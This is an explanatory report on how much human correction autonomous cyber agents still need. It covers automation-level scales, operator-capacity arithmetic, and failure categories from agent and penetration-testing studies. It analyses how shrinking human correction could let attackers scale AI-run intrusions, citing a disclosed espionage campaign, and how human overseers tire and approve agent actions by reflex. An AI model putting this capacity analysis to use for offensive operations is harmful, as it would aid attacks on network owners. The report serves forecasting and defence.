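# How Much Human Correction Autonomous Cyber Agents Still Need, and How Fast That Need Is Falling

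## What cyber agents do and what counts as human correction

A cyber agent is an AI model that uses software tools to act on computer systems, taking many steps towards a goal. Security firms use these agents to test networks at the owners' request, and attackers use them on networks without permission. In most of these operations, people still choose the target, approve some of the steps and repair the agent's mistakes. The repairs take skilled people's time, which limits how many operations a group with few such people can run.

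Public accounts of AI-run attacks usually give a single figure for the human share. For example, according to *BlueSTAR*'s (2026) summary of the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did 80–90% of the work and people were involved at four to six decision points. A forecaster needs to know what the people did at those points. The attack would have failed without them if they were fixing errors, but it might have gone ahead anyway if they were only giving permission.

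### The agent and its loop

NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. Unlike an ordinary script, which runs a fixed list of commands, an agent chooses its next action based on the result of its last one.

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes an agent's work as a repeating loop. The model makes a plan, selects a tool such as a web browser or a database query, carries out the action, and evaluates the result before choosing the next step. Many systems also store notes in memory. An agent can chain dozens of actions this way with no human input.

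Suppose a company wants to know which of its office computers run outdated software. The agent plans to list the machines, calls an inventory tool and gets back a list that is missing a whole floor. If the agent notices the gap and runs the inventory again, that is self-correction, which means detecting and repairing an error without human help. If it accepts the incomplete list, every later step relies on that list until a person notices the missing floor.

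### The phases of an attack

A multi-stage attack is an intrusion whose phases depend on one another, from finding a way in to taking data or causing damage. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides intrusions into seven phases and calls the sequence a kill chain. The term comes from US military doctrine, which uses the word "chain" because any one deficiency interrupts the process.

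A more detailed and widely used list is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The current version, v20, dates from 13 October 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026) and groups attacks on company networks under fifteen goals.

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker gathers information about possible targets. |
| Resource development | The attacker acquires the accounts, servers and software that the operation will use. |
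| Initial access | The attacker gets into the network. |
| Execution | The attacker runs hostile code on a machine. |
| Persistence | The attacker secures a way of staying in. |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker gains wider permissions. |
| Stealth | The attacker makes the activity look like normal use. |
| Defense impairment | The attacker damages the security tools that defenders rely on. |
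| Credential access | The attacker steals account names and passwords. |
| Discovery | The attacker works out how the network is laid out. |
| Lateral movement | The attacker moves from one machine to others. |
| Collection | The attacker gathers the data that the operation is after. |
| Command and control | The attacker communicates with the compromised machines. |
| Exfiltration | The attacker copies the data out. |
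| Impact | The attacker alters, disrupts or destroys systems or data. |

An attack can skip some of these goals and return to others several times, but some goals depend on others. For example, an attacker cannot collect data from a machine they have not reached.

Hutchins and his co-authors drew a lesson for defenders: one successful block breaks the chain. An unrepaired mistake by the attacking side has much the same effect. If an agent misreads the layout of a network, whatever relies on that layout goes wrong too, until the agent or a person puts it right. (A broken chain ends an attempt, though, and not necessarily a campaign. The groups that Hutchins and colleagues studied came back again and again.)

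Their paper also describes how much of this work people once did by hand. Self-spreading worms had long run without an operator, but they were crude. The targeted intrusions of the 2000s used malware that needed manual interaction. Once it had connected back, the intruders worked with their "hands on the keyboard". Reading a result and deciding what to try next used to require a person, and agents can now do much of it.

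### Direction, authorization, correction and upkeep

An intervention is any human act that affects an operation after the agent has started. Only some interventions are repairs. For example, a company may hire a tester to examine its network, and the tester may run an agent for the job under a written agreement.

Direction means setting or changing goals, targets or priorities. The tester does this on the first morning by giving the agent its assignment, and again on the second day, when the client asks for the guest wireless network to be tested before the office printers. Only the second-day change counts as an intervention, because the agent had not yet started when it received the original assignment.

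Authorization is an intervention that approves a step the agent could have taken without approval. For example, an agent proposes to scan a busy server, and the tester approves the scan after checking that the office has closed. Whether an agent has to ask depends on its level of automation, which is its position on a scale of how work and decisions are divided between a person and a machine.

A correction is a human intervention that fixes a failure the agent did not fix itself. For example, a tester might point out that the agent has spent an hour examining a printer it mistook for a file server.

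The remaining human actions are routine upkeep. They keep the operation running but don't change its aim, approve a step or repair an agent's failure. For example, the tester might renew an expired test account or restart a laptop after a power cut.

Borderline cases are common, and the most useful test is to ask what would have happened if the person had done nothing. The act was a correction if the agent's own error would have persisted, and an authorization if a capable agent would have been left waiting at an approval step that someone had built in. Replacing an expired password is therefore upkeep, but resupplying one that the agent received and then lost track of is a correction. One act can also belong to two categories, as when a tester approves a scan and fixes a wrong address in it. A careful record would list both the authorization and the correction.

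People intervene in ordinary software work for a mix of reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and 500,000 completed turns. The largest group of interruptions, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 5% changed the requirements midway, which is direction. Among the reasons the agent itself stopped, requests for missing credentials or access made up 12% (mostly upkeep, on the definitions above) and requests for approval or confirmation 11%. The 32% is not a measure of correction alone, because it combines repairs with facts that nobody had given the agent. A Claude model also classified the reasons, and the results may not carry over to cyber agents because they come from programming rather than intrusion.

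*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers through the screen, notes in its review of earlier studies that human overseers fix errors but also add their own context, preferences and expertise, and adapt the work when requirements change. Counting all of this as correction would overstate how often agents fail.

### Correction needed and correction supplied

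Even an accurate count of corrections can mislead, because logs record only the repairs people actually made (correction supplied). An analyst has to infer which repairs the operation required to succeed (correction needed).

An agent can receive fewer corrections than it needs, or more. Suppose a tester starts an agent on Friday evening and goes home, and the agent spends the weekend trying to reach a machine that somebody had switched off. Monday's log shows no interventions, although the agent needed at least one. Now suppose a colleague stops her agent every ten minutes and retypes commands that were already right. Her log shows many corrections, none of which the agent needed.

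Having a person watch an agent does not guarantee that needed corrections happen. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how scrutiny declines when agents outpace their reviewers, who over-trust the output and tire of repeated approval requests until they approve by reflex. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich observe that users who do not trust a robot step in much sooner. Some early interventions are sound, because their users often saw a robot heading into a dead end before the robot's own measures showed a problem.

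Users' trust in an agent also changes over time, so the amount of human correction can change without any improvement in the model. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

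Intervention counts are better evidence when paired with success rates. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. This makes it unlikely that people had simply stopped paying attention. The figures still do not show how much correction was needed, because they count interventions of every kind, not just corrections, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

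If an operation succeeded and the record is complete, the operation needed no more corrections than people gave it. If an operation failed after two corrections, it might have needed three or thirty to succeed, so the record doesn't give an upper limit.

How much correction an agent needs also depends on how reliable the result has to be. *READY*, a study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), compared two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. The first needed about a third more human work, so an agent's score without human help is not enough to tell how much correction it needs. Review is also not identical to correction, since reviewers check work that turns out to be fine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which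 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The survey describes how people use agents, so it does not show that the agents would have failed if they had run longer.

### Why operator time matters for forecasts

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that human involvement is a bottleneck on cyberattacks, and that removing it through full automation would let attackers work at greater scale. Partial automation already eases the bottleneck, and we can roughly estimate how much with simple arithmetic.

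A skilled operator who works 8 hours a day can handle 4 operations if each needs 2 hours of attention a day. If each needs only 10 minutes, the same operator can handle 48, a twelvefold increase without extra staff or longer hours.

Saving ten minutes of human attention adds far more capacity when little human work is left. Cutting the daily attention each operation needs from 120 minutes to 110 raises capacity from 4 operations to about 4.4, which nobody outside would notice. Cutting it from 20 minutes to 10 raises capacity from 24 to 48. A steady decline in correction could therefore produce almost no visible change in the number of attacks for a long time, and then a steep rise.

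Olsen and Goodrich give the general form of this calculation. Their "neglect tolerance" (NT) is the time a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and "interaction effort" (IE) is, roughly, the time a person spends on it at each return. One machine therefore takes up IE ÷ (IE + NT) of a person's time. The number of machines one person can run, which they call fan-out, is the inverse, (IE + NT) ÷ IE. An operation that takes 10 minutes of attention and then runs alone for 470 minutes has a fan-out of 480 ÷ 10 = 48, as before.

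Under this formula, long unattended runs are weak evidence by themselves. An agent that works alone for 110 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of help has a fan-out of 12. So does an agent that works alone for 330 minutes and then needs 30 minutes of help, perhaps because its errors have become harder to sort out by then. The person helping may spend most of those 30 minutes reading and thinking, which a count of typed commands would miss. Minutes of skilled attention are therefore a better measure than the number of interventions.

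Those minutes include direction, authorization and upkeep as well as correction. Suppose that of the original 120 minutes, 100 went on correction and 20 on everything else. If the agent never needed correcting, the operator could handle 480 ÷ 20 = 24 operations, and further improvements in the agent's reliability would not raise that number. Handing supervision to other software could raise it by reducing the demand on people, even if the working agents did not improve. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) predicts that automated supervisors will assist where human attention cannot keep up.

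All of these results are upper limits, because they assume that operations need help one at a time, in a convenient order, and that the operator can switch between them without losing time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) simulated one person controlling several drones and included the delays when vehicles queued for attention, when the operator had to get his bearings again, and, most importantly, when he had lost track of what was going on. These delays cut predicted capacity by up to 67%, and by 36% even in a highly automated set-up where the operator dealt only with exceptions. Controlling drones is different from running intrusions, but if the same reductions applied, the 48 operations would fall to about 31 in the milder case and 16 in the worse one.

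The arithmetic also leaves out every constraint except the operator's time. Computing power costs money, AI providers close accounts, defenders respond, and somebody has to make use of what an attack brings in. As the operator's minutes per operation approach zero, the number of operations the formula allows grows without bound, and these other constraints set the limit.

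## Placing an operation on a scale of automation

Counting an operator's minutes shows how much human work an operation takes, but not what kind. An operator could spend ten minutes a day reading results, choosing between plans or typing commands. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have used scales to describe how work is divided between the two. They developed these scales for undersea robots, aircraft and industrial plants. Writers on AI agents have recently adapted several of them, and a few have proposed scales specifically for security work.

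### Ten levels for one decision

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published the best-known scale in a 1978 report on controlling undersea robots. Its ten levels, slightly shortened, are:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
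4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person early enough to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides the person should know.
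10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) explains that Sheridan and Verplank built the levels by assigning five functions ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") to either the person or the computer. The list has since spread far beyond robotics, and now appears in Designing Buildings, an online encyclopaedia for the construction industry.

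The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for an operator's time. At level 5 the agent needs approval before it acts, so if it reaches a decision at midnight, it waits until morning. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator objects. The steps from 7 to 9 change only what the operator learns afterwards. This matters when reconstructing an incident, because an operator at level 9 may not know everything the agent did.

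The list has two versions, one from 1978 and one from 2000. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reprints the 2000 version, in which level 1 means no computer help at all. The computer first suggests a single option at level 4 in that version, but at level 3 in the 1978 one. Readers therefore need to know which version a paper uses to interpret a "level 4" in it.

### Rating four functions separately

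The ten levels mostly concern who decides, although a computer can also gather information or carry out actions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore proposes rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A phone's map app, for example, collects traffic data, analyses it and suggests a route, but the driver steers. The app would rate high on the first two functions, somewhere in the middle on deciding, and at the bottom on acting.

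Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also split the work into four functions, though not quite the same four. They named ten fixed combinations instead of rating each function freely. In the table, "both" means the person and the computer share the function.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting an option | Implementing it |
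|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
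| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A higher level does not always mean less human work. The computer handles implementation alone at level 3 but shares it with the person at level 4. Similarly, the computer generates all the options at level 7, but the person helps generate them at level 8.

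Kaber and Endsley had thirty students try the levels in a simple computer game, in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. In some of the ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, for a minute each time, and the students had to play by hand. The students eliminated more boxes when the computer helped with implementing. But they recovered worst from failures when they had been queuing boxes in advance, at levels 3 and 8, apparently because they were thinking about later moves and not paying attention to the current one. They understood the state of the game better at levels where they did not have to select the option alone.

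How much human time a failure takes may therefore depend on what the person was doing just before it. The evidence comes from a short game with students, so it is only suggestive for an intrusion that lasts days.

### Adding the difficulty of the job

Neither approach measures how hard the task was. An agent that finishes without help on a three-machine practice network with no defenders would get the same top rating for independence as one that finishes without help on a thousand-machine company network watched by a security team.

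NIST's framework for unmanned vehicles handles this with three axes. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*, Huang and Messina (2007) rate a system's independence from humans together with the complexity of its mission and environment, and call the combined result "contextual autonomous capability". Mission complexity includes tactical behaviour, collaboration, planning and situation awareness.

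ALFUS was made for robots, but the idea carries over easily to cyber agents. If an agent's need for help falls from one year to the next, an analyst should check whether the test network stayed the same. But ALFUS does not supply the measurements. *Autonomy levels*, from roboticlab.eu, describes it as a model for combining several test metrics, so somebody still has to choose the metrics and weight them.

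### Scales for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. The paper names each of its five levels after the user's role and illustrates all five with one agent whose task is to explain the economic impact of generative AI.

1. Operator: the user plans and runs the work, and the agent helps when asked, for example by suggesting search terms.
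2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan together and work in parallel. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over, for instance if the agent gets stuck repeating the same search.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way of taking control directly.
4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only for permission in specified risky situations.
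5. Observer: the agent has full autonomy, and the user can only monitor it.

The wording of the last two levels follows *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the scale to set how strictly companies should govern the agents they build for themselves.

Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent ranks low on autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent can rank high on a narrow job. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run all day without supervision, but we would learn almost nothing from this about what it could do on a network.

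The design also limits what an intervention log can show. At the observer level the user can only watch, so the log will contain no corrections, however many the agent needed. The "user" in this scale can also be another AI. If one agent approves another's actions, the working agent is still at the approver level even though no person is involved, so an analyst interested in human work has to check whether the user is a person.

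### Scales for security work

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the six levels of automation used for self-driving cars. Level 0 is work without tools, and at level 5 the AI would handle every security task in all conditions without human intervention. In *CAI Fluency* (2025), the AI at level 1 does jobs such as filtering alerts while the person keeps full control. At level 4, it handles complex situations and makes tactical decisions, while the person gives strategic guidance and deals with exceptions. Both papers discuss CAI, an open-source framework for building security agents that is meant to operate at level 4 with a human supervisor.

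Defenders have their own scales. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) defines five levels, from 0 to 4, for the teams that watch company networks for attacks. At level 2, the software proposes a response and waits for an analyst to approve critical actions. At level 3, it involves analysts only in exceptional cases. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) uses four unnumbered modes: manual, assisted, augmented and autonomous.

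The same level number means different things on these scales. At level 4, the top of the scale for security operations centres, analysts only audit decisions occasionally, but level 4 on the CAI scale still leaves exceptions to a person. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares several more scales. Level 4 for cars means that the system handles its own failures, while on a scale from the testing organisation METR it means that an AI can do tasks about a day long, which is a measure of competence rather than design. The same term can also describe either the AI or the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists one scale on which the AI is the consultant, at level 2, and Feng's scale, on which the user is the consultant, at level 3.

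*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) applied one scale to 82 research systems. It rated 39 of the 47 offensive systems (83%) at level 3, meaning they mostly ran without human approval. Most of the 35 defensive systems were spread over levels 0 to 2, with a small minority at level 3. These ratings do not show that AI is better at attack than at defence. The offensive agents often worked in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), where a mistake harms nobody and there is little reason to require approval, whereas a defensive agent on a live network can lock out real employees.

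### A worked rating

Suppose a tester runs an agent on a client's network, with permission. The table below rates each of Parasuraman's four functions in five phases of the test. A function gets 2 if the agent did it alone, 1 if the agent and the tester shared it, and 0 if the tester did it.

| Phase | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting | Total (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
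| Reconnaissance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Initial access | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Discovery | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Lateral movement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Collection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In reconnaissance, the agent lists the company's public machines without help. It then finds several possible ways in, and the tester helps judge them and picks one that cannot disrupt the payroll system. During discovery, the agent mistakes some printers for file servers, and the tester relabels them. For lateral movement, the agent chooses each machine and waits for the tester's approval. Finally, the tester picks and reads a few sample files that will convince the client, and the agent copies them on command.

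The total is 30 points out of 40, so the tester could report that the operation was 75% automated. The tester could also truthfully say that the agent carried out 100% of the actions, because every score in the "acting" column is a 2. The figure for deciding is 50%. A published percentage, such as the 80–90% for the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, is hard to interpret without an explanation of what was counted.

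Discovery and lateral movement have the same total, 7, but the tester did different work in each. In lateral movement, the tester authorized actions, and the agent would have carried on if the client had waived the approvals. In discovery, the tester corrected the agent, which would otherwise have gone looking for files on printers. The approvals might take five minutes in all, while sorting out the map might take an hour.

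Suppose the tester repeats the job a month later and the score rises to 31. The client may have dropped the approvals, which would raise "deciding" in lateral movement from 1 to 2, or a better model may have labelled the printers correctly. Only the second change means that the agent needed less correction.

Feng's scale works no better if the tester has to choose one level for the whole test, because the tester was an observer during reconnaissance, a consultant during initial access, a collaborator during discovery, an approver during lateral movement and an operator during collection.

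### Objections to the scales

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that defining levels of autonomy is not useful. It had seen the military services spend time and money on definitions and then use the levels as roadmaps for building drones. The board objected that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that the split between person and computer can differ for each function and change during the mission, so no vehicle operates at a single level throughout.

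The board also complained that people read the levels as steps of increasing difficulty. The steps are not equal in size either. The ratings only put the possibilities in order, but averaging them treats them as measured amounts. The worked rating counts a shared function as exactly half of an automated one, without a good reason. If a shared function counted as a quarter, the test would be 70% automated, and if it counted as three-quarters, 80%.

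Sheridan's scale has a fair defence, most of which comes from the board itself. The scale was a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and an order is enough for that. The board's replacement keeps the useful part. Under it, designers explicitly assign each function to the person or the computer, and allow for changes between mission phases and between "echelons", from the pilot of one vehicle up to the commander of the mission. The table above covers functions and phases. Echelons are worth adding for cyber operations, because an agent may run a whole intrusion alone while a person higher up still picks the targets.

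Another objection is that levels describe how someone set up a system, not how well it works. Feng and his colleagues accept this and recommend measuring the two separately. They note that most agent evaluations use capability benchmarks, which leave out the user. The level an operator chooses does give weak evidence of the agent's competence, since people whose operations keep failing will probably supervise more closely. But trust can lag behind ability, as it did among new users of Claude Code.

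Critics also object that a single line from human control to computer control suggests that people and machines simply swap work. Automation also creates new tasks for people, such as checking outputs and keeping track of what the machine has done. High automation can also coexist with strong human control, as when an agent does everything but the tester has a complete log and a stop button. The objection applies more to popular versions of the scales than to the original work, since Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

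It is less clear whether the scales can predict how people will perform. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a human-factors journal's special issue on this question, which opens with a critical article by David Kaber, co-author of the ten-level table above. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of his criticism. They write that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should move from artificial tasks to real working environments. Wickens (2017) defends the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argues that a trade-off model can address some of Kaber's concerns: more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails.

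The critics seem right about prediction, at least for now, because much of the evidence comes from games and simulators. An analyst can still use the four functions just to describe an operation, provided that nobody adds their ratings together.

### Why the remaining interventions can be the hardest

A rating also leaves out how difficult the remaining human work is. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make this work harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator mostly watches the system and occasionally has to take over.

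To take over from an automated system, an operator needs to know how the process behaves and what it is doing at that moment. People forget knowledge they rarely use. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn the plant's current state, but an operator who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time to do this. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

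Watching is hard, too. Bainbridge cites studies showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot made up for a failing engine. The pilot did not notice until the autopilot failed, and the plane fell almost to the surface of the Pacific before the crew regained control.

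A 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris, which MITRE reviews, provides some experimental support for this. People coped best with a failure if they had been working manually beforehand, and worst if they had been relying on full automation.

Similarly, a person called in to help a cyber agent after a night of unattended work has to read what the agent tried, decide which results are real and find the first mistake, which may be many steps back. As agents improve, the easy corrections will also tend to disappear first. Suppose an agent needs twelve corrections a day at 5 minutes each, and its successor needs three at 25 minutes each. The number of corrections falls by 75%, but the time a person spends on them rises from 60 minutes a day to 75.

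Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, might therefore require the most investment in training. The same could happen with intrusions, because today's experienced operators learned by doing the work themselves, and newcomers who have only supervised agents may not be able to rescue an agent that gets stuck.

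But an attacker, unlike a pilot in flight, can often give up on a stuck intrusion and try another target. The hardest corrections are then never made, so the log contains only the easier ones. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest for operations against one particular target, where giving up means failing.

### Choosing a scale

The right scale depends on the question.

| Question | Scale to use | What it leaves open |
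|---|---|---|
| Will the operation continue if nobody answers? | Sheridan and Verplank | Whether the agent would succeed. The level applies to one decision at a time. |
| Which parts of the work do people still do? | Parasuraman and colleagues, phase by phase | Why people do them, and how long they take. |
| Might a person struggle to take over after a failure? | Endsley and Kaber | Whether results from a short game hold for real intrusions. |
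| Were two operations equally difficult? | Huang and Messina | Which metrics to use and how to weight them. |
| How can the user step in? | Feng and colleagues | Whether the agent needs the help, and whether the user is human. |
| How does a security tool divide the work? | The security scale that its makers used | How it compares with tools rated on other scales. |

The best starting point for judging how much correction an agent needs is a table of the four functions by phase. For every function that a person performed or shared, the analyst should note how many minutes it took and whether the person was involved for direction, authorization, correction or upkeep. If the record does not give the reason, it is better to leave the entry blank than to guess from an overall percentage.

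## Which kinds of failure bring a human back in

Logs usually record what a person typed when they stepped in, but seldom why, so an analyst has to infer the reason from what the agent had seen and done up to that point. This is worth doing because the causes will probably become less common at different rates. A better model may stop misreading tool output, but a step that requires human approval will remain until somebody removes it.

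### Assigning a cause to each intervention

For each intervention, the analyst can answer the questions below in order and stop at the first "yes". The order is adapted from a decision tree in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In that paper's pilot, annotators disagreed about the kind of error when they had no decision tree.

1. Was the agent's work sound when the person stepped in? Record an approval point if the person gave permission, or a judgement call if they changed the course of the work.
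2. Did the model refuse to continue, or did a technical fault stop it, such as a crashed server or a provider's content filter? Record a refusal or technical block.
3. If neither applies, find the earliest error that led to the trouble. Was the assignment unclear, or did the agent misunderstand it? Record a misunderstood goal.
4. Did the agent state something it had never observed? Record an invented result.
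5. Had the agent known a relevant fact earlier, and then lost it or stopped applying it? Record lost facts.
6. Did the agent misread its surroundings, overlook something or fail to check? Record misread surroundings.
7. Did the agent have the information it needed and still choose the wrong steps, or carry out the right ones wrongly? Record bad planning.

If the record isn't enough to answer these questions, the cause is unknown. Bad planning comes last because almost any failure looks like the result of a bad plan in hindsight.

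A tester might type the same correction for five different kinds of failure. Suppose the tester asks for a list of every office computer that runs outdated software, and the agent leaves out twelve laptops. The agent may have taken "computer" to mean desktop machines (misunderstood goal) or reported on a floor it never scanned (invented result). It may have found the laptops but later dropped them from its notes (lost facts), or overlooked a warning that the scan was incomplete (misread surroundings). Or it may have run the scan at midnight even though it knew the laptops were only switched on during the day (bad planning).

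A failure's symptom is therefore a poor guide to its cause. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 44 failed runs fit the label "incorrect verification". The original error was a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handoff between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective brief in 2.

Technical blocks are especially easy to mistake for an agent's error. The same researchers searched a public collection that includes 58 failed runs by one team of agents, and found that a provider's content filter had crashed 26 of those runs. In 25 of the 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection labels all 25 as the fault of one agent or another.

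### What HORIZON found

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied where and why agents break down as tasks get longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, released in April 2026, covers using websites, running commands on an operating system, querying databases and moving objects with simulated robot arms, but not cyberattacks.

The researchers measured a task's length by the fewest useful actions a perfect agent would need, which they call H*, so that wasted steps would not make a simple task count as a long one. Finding and buying a pair of headphones for under $200 on a website has an H* of 8, even if an actual agent takes fifty steps to do it.

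They lengthened tasks either by inserting required steps, such as a permission check, or by joining separate tasks into one. Inserting steps gives H*(s) = H*(base) + Δ(s), where s is the level of extension and Δ grows with s. Joining s tasks gives H*(s) = H*₁ + … + H*ₛ + ε(s), where ε is the extra work of switching between them. For websites and operating systems, they started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a baseline run, so an impossible starting task could not explain the later failures.

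The study collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks, using variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4. As tasks got longer, success rates held steady or fell slowly, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for website tasks and later for operating system and database tasks, while agents failed at robot tasks after even small extensions. Stronger models have since been released, including the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families, so the task lengths at which these agents failed are probably out of date.

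Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories. One run can belong to several.

| HORIZON category | What goes wrong, with an example | Mainly in long tasks? | Cause in the procedure above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings change or the agent misses a change. A page loads slowly, and the agent acts on the wrong person's profile. | No | Misread surroundings |
| Instruction | The instruction is unclear or the agent grasps only part of it. Told to use the "mismatching" bowl, it uses the matching one. | No | Misunderstood goal |
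| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact. It assumes that every database table records a creation date. | No | Misread surroundings or invented result |
| Planning error | The agent picks the wrong steps, order or action. It deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete. | No | Bad planning |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying something it still has on record. Told to buy only new goods, it later picks a refurbished one. | Yes | Lost facts |
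| Memory limitation | Earlier information no longer fits in the agent's memory. It scrolls down a long list and loses the figures from the top. | Yes | Lost facts |
| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an early mistake. One missing filter inflates every total that follows. | Yes | Whatever caused the early mistake |

As tasks grew longer, planning and memory failures became the main kinds of failure. The researchers explain that a longer task has many more possible sub-plans, makes an early wrong turn harder to undo, and gives the agent more to remember while new observations keep arriving.

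Across all task lengths, 72.5% of failures arose in the course of the work (environment, instruction, planning and accumulated errors). The other 27.5% came from limits in the agent's design (memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions). Memory limits and forgetting therefore account for less than 27.5% of failures overall, whatever their share in the longest tasks. The paper gives 3,100 as the number of all runs in one place and the number of failed runs in another, so it is unclear how many failures these percentages cover.

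The labels are only moderately reliable. Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge did the large-scale labelling, and its agreement with one human annotator on 40 runs was higher, at 0.84. This doesn't show that the judge was more accurate than the experts, because it may only have matched one person's reading of the categories.

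Penetration tests, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, show a similar shift. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed runs by five AI systems. It attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools, missing knowledge or incorrect tool use, and 58% to poor planning or losing track of the state of the work. Forgetting earlier findings accounted for 18% of all failures.

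On web exercises that took one to three steps, gaps in tools and knowledge caused 68% of the failures. On a practice company network, where success took five to ten linked steps, errors in planning and tracking caused 79%. The number of steps may not explain the whole change, because the two settings also differ in other ways. But the results agree with HORIZON's pattern, which makes it more likely that the pattern carries over to attacks.

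### Where the first error enters

The person called in sees the last stage of a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, traced 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems back to the first error that mattered. Most of the agents were answering research questions, and a few were writing programs.

The median first error came 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 100-step run, that would mean an error at about step 18 that becomes visible at about step 85. For 88 of the runs, people had previously marked the decisive mistake. The researchers placed the first error before that mistake in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11. When the first error came before it, the plan usually already contained the wrong assumption that the "decisive" step acted on.

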